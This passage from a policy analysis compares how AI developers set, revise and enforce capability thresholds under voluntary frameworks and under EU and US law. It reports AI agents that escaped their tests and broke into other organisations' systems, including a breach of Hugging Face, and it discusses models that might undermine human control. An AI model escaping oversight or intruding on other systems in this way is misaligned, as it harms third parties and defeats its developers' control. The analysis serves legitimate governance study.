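That is coherent, but if the shortage ended and AI's contribution stayed the same, progress could jump to 10 × 2.5 = 25 points a year with no warning from the threshold.

Anthropic attributed the July change to issues that had "come up in discussion", but it had not named such issues in advance as evidence that would justify a change. The strongest point in Anthropic's favour is still that it declared the revised threshold met in November.

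### Novel weapons

The revised threshold for advanced weapons changed both how much a model must contribute and whom it would help. In March 2025, the threshold covered models that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources. Since May 2026, it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for one of a small number of leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred worldwide. With such a model, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could develop and use a weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

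The newer text is stricter in that it covers teams much smaller than a state programme. But it requires the model to replace a specialist, while the older text required only substantial help. A model that made a state's weapons scientists three times as fast without replacing any of them could have crossed the 2025 threshold but might not cross the current one. In its changelog, Anthropic explains the May revision only as an attempt to "better track the threat model of concern".

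### The dropped pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy separated what the company would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic now says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own.

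Its reason is that the danger depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. An invented example shows what this argument requires. Suppose that a careful developer creates a 1% chance of catastrophe and two rivals create 3% each, all independently. The total risk with and without the careful developer is

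1 − 0.99 × 0.97² ≈ 6.9%

1 − 0.97² ≈ 5.9%

A pause would therefore make the world less safe only if it raised each rival's risk from 3% to more than about 3.5%. That might happen if the rivals depended on the careful company's research or copied its standards. Anthropic's policy does not quantify either effect.

By the tests above, this is the weakest of Anthropic's revisions. It loosened a central commitment soon after the company had said that a threshold was becoming hard to rule out. It also did not rest on new evidence that rivals were exploiting the company's caution, since Anthropic conceded that this "has not yet arisen". The capability thresholds remained, but crossing one no longer had the same consequence, which readers who compared only the definitions would have missed.

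What remains of the pledge depends on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed in two cases, both involving models past the AI research threshold:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then at least match their precautions.

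If the evidence about competitors is inconclusive, neither promise applies. This reverses the burden of proof that Anthropic accepted in 2025, when doubt about a model called for stronger safeguards.

Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, and the company's recent delay of at least six weeks shows that it still does. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. Anthropic's critics were also not satisfied when it declared the research threshold met. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

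### Competitor clauses

Under OpenAI's clause, by contrast, a competitor's carelessness can lead OpenAI to lower its own safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes among the leading developers and promised to "rigorously confirm" any such change before adjusting to it.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is weak by itself. If that developer's safeguards stopped 50% of attacks, OpenAI could go from stopping 90% to stopping 51% and still keep the promise. The main limit on weakening safeguards therefore has to be the requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

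OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, also considers the risk from other companies' models and their known safeguards when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not attach the clause's conditions to this step, so a competitor's release could affect what counts as sufficient without any public announcement.

OpenAI may struggle to use the formal clause honestly, because it can hardly confirm rigorously that its rivals' safeguards are worse if it can't tell what they are doing. In its November proposal for shared standards, *People must remain in control of the future*, it complained that it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It also said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

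If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic has committed to making a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Using competitors to raise standards seems healthier than relaxing standards to match them, because a mistake about the rival wastes effort instead of weakening protection.

### What OpenAI removed and has yet to replace

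OpenAI (2023) called its first framework a "living document" but did not change it until April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI then removed the two lowest of its four risk levels, Low and Medium, because they had played no part in its decisions. Mowshowitz accepted that they could be called non-functional, but missed them as a scale for comparing models. A Medium rating could also have served as an early warning if OpenAI had attached a response to it.

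Removing persuasion was more contentious. The first framework had set the Critical level for persuasion at content that could make almost anyone act on beliefs contrary to their own interests. In 2025, OpenAI decided to track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and that problems such as political manipulation called for usage rules and responses from society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that society has a role but did not think this excused OpenAI.

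Google came to the opposite conclusion five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a new threshold for models that could be misused to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The two companies had much the same evidence, so their different choices probably reflect different judgements about what a safety framework is for.

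OpenAI has revised its Critical thresholds too little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, and its announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework.

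OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the document, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face and the preliminary results for Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. Such evidence ought to change a framework, but the August post contained no new thresholds, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten text by early December.

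OpenAI has since changed its practice. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's new *safety cases*, structured arguments that a model is safe enough. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI now thinks developers should train the most capable models without live internet access.

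Here OpenAI tightened its practice without changing its thresholds, whereas critics usually accuse companies of weakening their written policies to suit a model. Tightening practice is better for safety in the short run, but outsiders can't tell which of the new measures are lasting commitments or what level of ability would trigger the next ones.

### Lower levels at Google

Google's April 2026 revision added two Tracked Capability Levels, which Flynn and colleagues describe as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that they might undermine human control. A tracked level marks an ability that already requires its own safeguards, unlike an alert threshold.

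The change came eight months after one of Google's models reached the alert threshold for weapons. The timing is not suspicious, because the change made the framework stricter. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, finds the new definitions vague. The only difference between the two weapons levels is that the lower one covers "significant" harm and the higher one "severe" harm, and Google does not explain how these differ.

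This vagueness could undo some of the benefit. Google could place a worrying model at the lower level and apply lighter safeguards, whereas the old framework would have required it to decide whether the harm was severe. The GovAI post still judges the new levels an improvement and recommends that other companies consider something similar. It also notes that Google doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree.

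### Nine of twelve companies

A caption in *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article in The Business Times, says that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution, "only to move the goalposts as competitive pressures mounted". The caption gives no source.

No published study seems to have found nine companies that loosened their limits under competitive pressure, so the claim that nine out of twelve did should carry little weight until someone produces one. The number may come from a misreading of METR's December 2025 count of frameworks, in which nine out of twelve companies had capability thresholds, though the match could be a coincidence.

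The documented cases support a narrower criticism, that Anthropic and OpenAI both take competitors into account in their rules and that Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping a central promise.

### Procedures that would discipline revision

OpenAI has promised to review its framework at least once a year. This helps because the company has to reconsider its limits even when no model is near them. But OpenAI didn't promise to publish the outcome, so if a review changes nothing, outsiders can't tell what it found. Anthropic tied its reviews to events instead, and in 2025 promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

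Both companies publish reasons for their changes, and Anthropic's record is more detailed. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has sections on the latest revisions to its research and weapons thresholds. The company has also published marked-up comparisons for several versions of its policy, but its page of past versions lists none for 2.0 or 3.0, the two largest rewrites.

Anthropic's record of safety goals is a better example to follow. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of each goal the company has completed or meaningfully changed, so anyone can check the result against it. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, with a target of January 2027, and reported completing it in October. A similar archive for thresholds could show the old text, the new text and how the company's current models rate under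 each. Readers could then see whether a revision changed a model's rating, as it would if the model crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needs outside approval to revise its thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers, but it can't veto a new threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

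Both have also written separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company will keep developing its voluntary framework alongside the legal one, and that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. A company with two documents can change its voluntary thresholds without necessarily changing what it has told regulators.

None of the three developers appears to use provisional limits that expire. Anthropic came closest with an early commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one, but it dropped this commitment in March 2025 as needlessly complex. An expiry date would suit thresholds set on thin evidence, provided that a stricter limit then takes over. If the limit simply lapsed, the developer would gain by doing nothing. For example, a developer could set an alert at a time horizon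 of 14 hours for six months, after which it falls to 7 hours unless the developer publishes evidence for keeping the threshold at 14 hours or raising it. The developer would then have a reason to collect that evidence promptly.

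## How thresholds are enforced

A developer that writes its own thresholds can ignore them unless somebody outside the company can stop it. How much a threshold constrains a developer therefore depends on who sets it, who checks whether a model has crossed it, and what happens if the developer proceeds anyway.

| Rules | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
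| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, within the Code's rules | The developer, outside evaluators and the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Mainly the developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | Mainly the developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
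| White House testing | The federal government, in an unpublished document | Federal testers | None |

None of the three laws sets a tolerated probability of harm.

### The EU's rules

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk, the class that normally starts at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another way that it complies with the Act.

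Signatories must define *systemic risk tiers* for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, though they may also include estimates of risk. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Read literally, this last requirement means OpenAI now needs a cyber tier above Critical, the highest level in its voluntary framework, because Astra has already reached Critical.

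The developer also writes *acceptance criteria*, which explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It has to justify these criteria for each danger and for the overall risk. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it can't go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced that risk.

The decision must include a safety margin. Under the Code, the margin should allow for abilities that improve after the test, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people bypass. But the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and doesn't specify a size. In the earlier example of a 40-hour limit, a developer could set its alert at 22 hours or at 5.6 hours and claim a margin either way. The Commission would have to argue about doubling times and elicitation to show that 22 hours was too high.

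The Code regulates a threshold's form and the reasoning behind it, but lets the developer choose the level. If one company sets its tier at an uplift of 2 and another at 5, both tiers are measurable. The Commission can challenge the justification for 5, but has no official figure to compare that number with.

Developers check their own models first and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each one. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before then (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*,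 2026).

The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act, or for refusing its requests to provide information, give access to a model or take measures. Reaching a tier is not an offence in itself. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. If they change the framework significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect fines for violations.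 When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that these requirements would formalise practices it and many other developers already followed.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. These would help with the weakest part of California's law, which relies mostly on developers to notice and admit that they have broken their own rules.

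The fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose that delaying a model would cost a developer $300 million, and that regulators catch half of all violations. A fine would have to exceed

$300 million ÷ 0.5 = $600 million

before breaking the rule became a bad bet. The EU's maximum reaches that level for a company with a turnover equivalent to $20 billion. California's attorney general would have to prove 600 separate violations. A federal discussion draft described in FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day, which would take more than a year and a half to add up to the same amount. A lawsuit might hurt a company more through bad publicity than through the fine.

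### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found figures between 50 and 100 deaths, along with the same $1 billion, in all the American bills it compared. The EU's definition is broader and includes damage to infrastructure, the environment and people's rights.

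These figures specify how bad an outcome must be, but not how likely. A model with a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing an attack that kills 100 people has an expected toll of 10 deaths a year. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the expected toll would be 0.00001, but the attack would still kill 100 people, well above the statutory figure. A court would probably call the larger risk material and the smaller one immaterial. But the two probabilities differ by a factor of a million, and "foreseeable and material" doesn't define where in that range a developer's duties begin.

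Adding a tolerated probability, such as 1 in 100,000 a year, would turn SB 53's definition into a risk threshold. The law doesn't need such a probability because it uses the figure in its definition to decide which dangers developers must plan for and report, not which models they may release. It would need one to ban models that were too risky.

The requirement of a single incident also leaves a gap. If criminals used a model in 30 attacks that killed 40 people each, 1,200 people would die without any attack reaching the required number of deaths. The definition makes no distinction between an incident that kills 51 people and one that kills a million.

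A harm figure can also protect developers. Under another Illinois bill, SB 3444, developers would not be liable for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Since a different bill requires developers to prepare for disasters of a similar size, the number alone is a poor guide to how strict a law is.

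### When nothing could breach the threshold

A law can set one limit for all developers or require each developer to keep to its own, as SB 53 does. The second approach works well when a developer states its limit precisely. If a company publishes a cut-off score of 80% and then releases a model that scored 82% without the promised safeguards, the attorney general has a simple case.

Suppose another company promises in its framework to add extra safeguards "when a model poses a severe risk that we consider unacceptable". Its new model scores 95% on the same test and triples novices' success in a laboratory trial, but the company releases it without extra safeguards. The attorney general can't easily show that the company broke its promise, because the company can reply that it did not consider the risk unacceptable.

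The state could also argue that the framework never complied with the law, because a phrase like this does not describe a threshold. But SB 53 does not require thresholds to be numeric or even measurable, so a court might disagree. Or the state could claim that the company misled the public, if internal messages showed that staff did think the risk was unacceptable or were secretly using an 80% cut-off. That would probably depend on an employee coming forward, and the law protects those who do.

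This example is close to current practice. All twelve developers in SaferAI's review scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of SB 53. The law therefore gives developers a reason to stay vague, because a company that publishes a number takes on a legal risk that vaguer rivals avoid.

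In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model rated High for cyberattacks, and the group said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. If that defence succeeds, a developer can decide what its own rule means after being accused of breaking it.

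The EU's Code handles the vague framework better because it requires tiers to be measurable. If a tier depends on what the developer considers unacceptable, the Commission can object before any model approaches it. The developer could respond with a measurable cut-off of 99%, but the dispute would then be about whether it had justified that number.

### Voluntary checks

The federal government has relied on cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the testing framework by the beginning of August but had not published it by September. Companies don't have to take part, and neither they nor the government has to release the results. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted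 Astra and called the process "productive".

Such testing may well find problems that a company then fixes. But outsiders can't tell what standard Astra had to meet, whether it did, or what would have happened if it hadn't. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to release the framework.

The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that it provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, while Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all developers of the most capable models, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. Auditors can confirm that a company ran the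 tests it promised, but they can check whether a model is within a limit only if that limit is written down.

In September, Anthropic went further and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Inside access can change an evaluator's results. METR attributed its higher estimate of the acceleration in Anthropic's models to data from unreleased models, which an evaluator limited to public products would not have had. But Anthropic still made the decision to declare the threshold met. An evaluator with inside access can embarrass a company that ignores its findings, if the company lets it publish them, but cannot make the company act.

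### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

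Under the bill described in Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess AI companies periodically. A company could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal body could suspend a model.

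Unlike SB 53, this procedure doesn't depend on the developer's own thresholds, so a company couldn't protect itself by writing a vague framework. But the government would have the burden of proof, and the evidence is usually inconclusive close to a threshold. OpenAI restricted its own work because of early doubts about Astra, but those doubts would probably not have persuaded a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. A model with a 5% chance of enabling a catastrophe over the next three years might never count as an imminent danger, although that risk would give its developer good reason to add safeguards.

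*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not require the same for the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

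Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved. The government forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June, and a court hearing would protect companies from officials who act without good evidence or for political reasons. Bullock, despite his criticism, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it did more than other leading developers had. Hashim says the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated research are better than those of its main rival.

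Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would set standards for evaluators and make it easier to block a model. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the set of proposals behind the company's draft, recommends a lower limit of 10<sup>25</sup>, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. The framework suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

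Both bills would override some state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic told lawmakers that its bill's wording on this was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trahan has also been revising the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would override only weaker state laws and would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

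### What enforcement has happened

The Commission has asked many questions but has not yet fined anyone under its new powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after those powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their specific duties. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

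By early November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told reporters that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that developers were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. A regulator that depends on developers' reports will therefore miss incidents that the developers haven't noticed.

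The Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI for December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The companies may argue that the AI Act didn't apply, because it has exemptions for research and the escapes happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

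In the United States, the strongest action against a model used export controls, which normally govern sales of sensitive technology abroad, rather than a risk threshold. Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June because of restrictions under these controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access resumed the next day, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The episode shows that the government can stop a model quickly. Companies might prefer a published limit because they can't prepare for an unexpected order. California does not appear to have fined any developer under SB 53.

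The legal force of capability thresholds remains untested. No regulator has publicly penalised a developer for crossing one, and the planned European cases concern escaped agents and risk assessment.

### Whether the law should set the number

A binding limit would apply to every company, so developers would have less need for clauses that depend on what their competitors do. They would also gain nothing from vague wording, and those who profit from taking risks would no longer be the only ones deciding how much risk to accept.

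The main difficulty is proving whether a model exceeds the threshold. If the law allowed a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of catastrophe and competent estimates differed tenfold, the company's expert could testify to 1 in 200,000 and the government's to 1 in 20,000. A judge would have no good way to choose between them. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most capable models, partly because the technology changes so fast. A legislature that picked a number now would be choosing between methods that specialists still dispute.

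A limit on a test score is much easier to enforce, but it goes out of date, as Magic's coding threshold did. Hashim makes a related complaint about Anthropic's draft, which would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The obvious remedy is for legislators to decide how much harm to tolerate, and for an agency to choose the tests and cut-offs and revise them as models improve. The EU already does something similar with its compute limit, which the Commission can change without a new law.

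Legal limits would also give developers a stronger reason to test with poor tools. Outside evaluators could do their own elicitation, but this wouldn't help if developers could choose the least thorough evaluator. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators and setting their fees. Companies would probably resist. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry already object to the "aggressive auditing regime" in a House draft that required licensed auditors.

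Some senators have considered a rule without a numeric threshold. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a requirement known as a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty would cover dangers that nobody thought to list, and a developer couldn't satisfy it by scoring just under a cut-off. But "reasonable" is also a vague threshold. A developer might learn what it means only after a dispute, and if courts looked to common industry practice, the standard would be low if most developers were careless.

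Published cut-offs could make a duty of care more precise. The law could require every developer to state a measurable cut-off and explain how it was derived, and could treat an unexplained breach as evidence that the developer had not taken reasonable care. It could also stop a developer from raising the cut-off after a model has crossed it, unless a regulator agrees. The government would not have to choose the number. A company could still pick one that was far too high, but it would have to defend that choice in public when rivals had picked lower ones.
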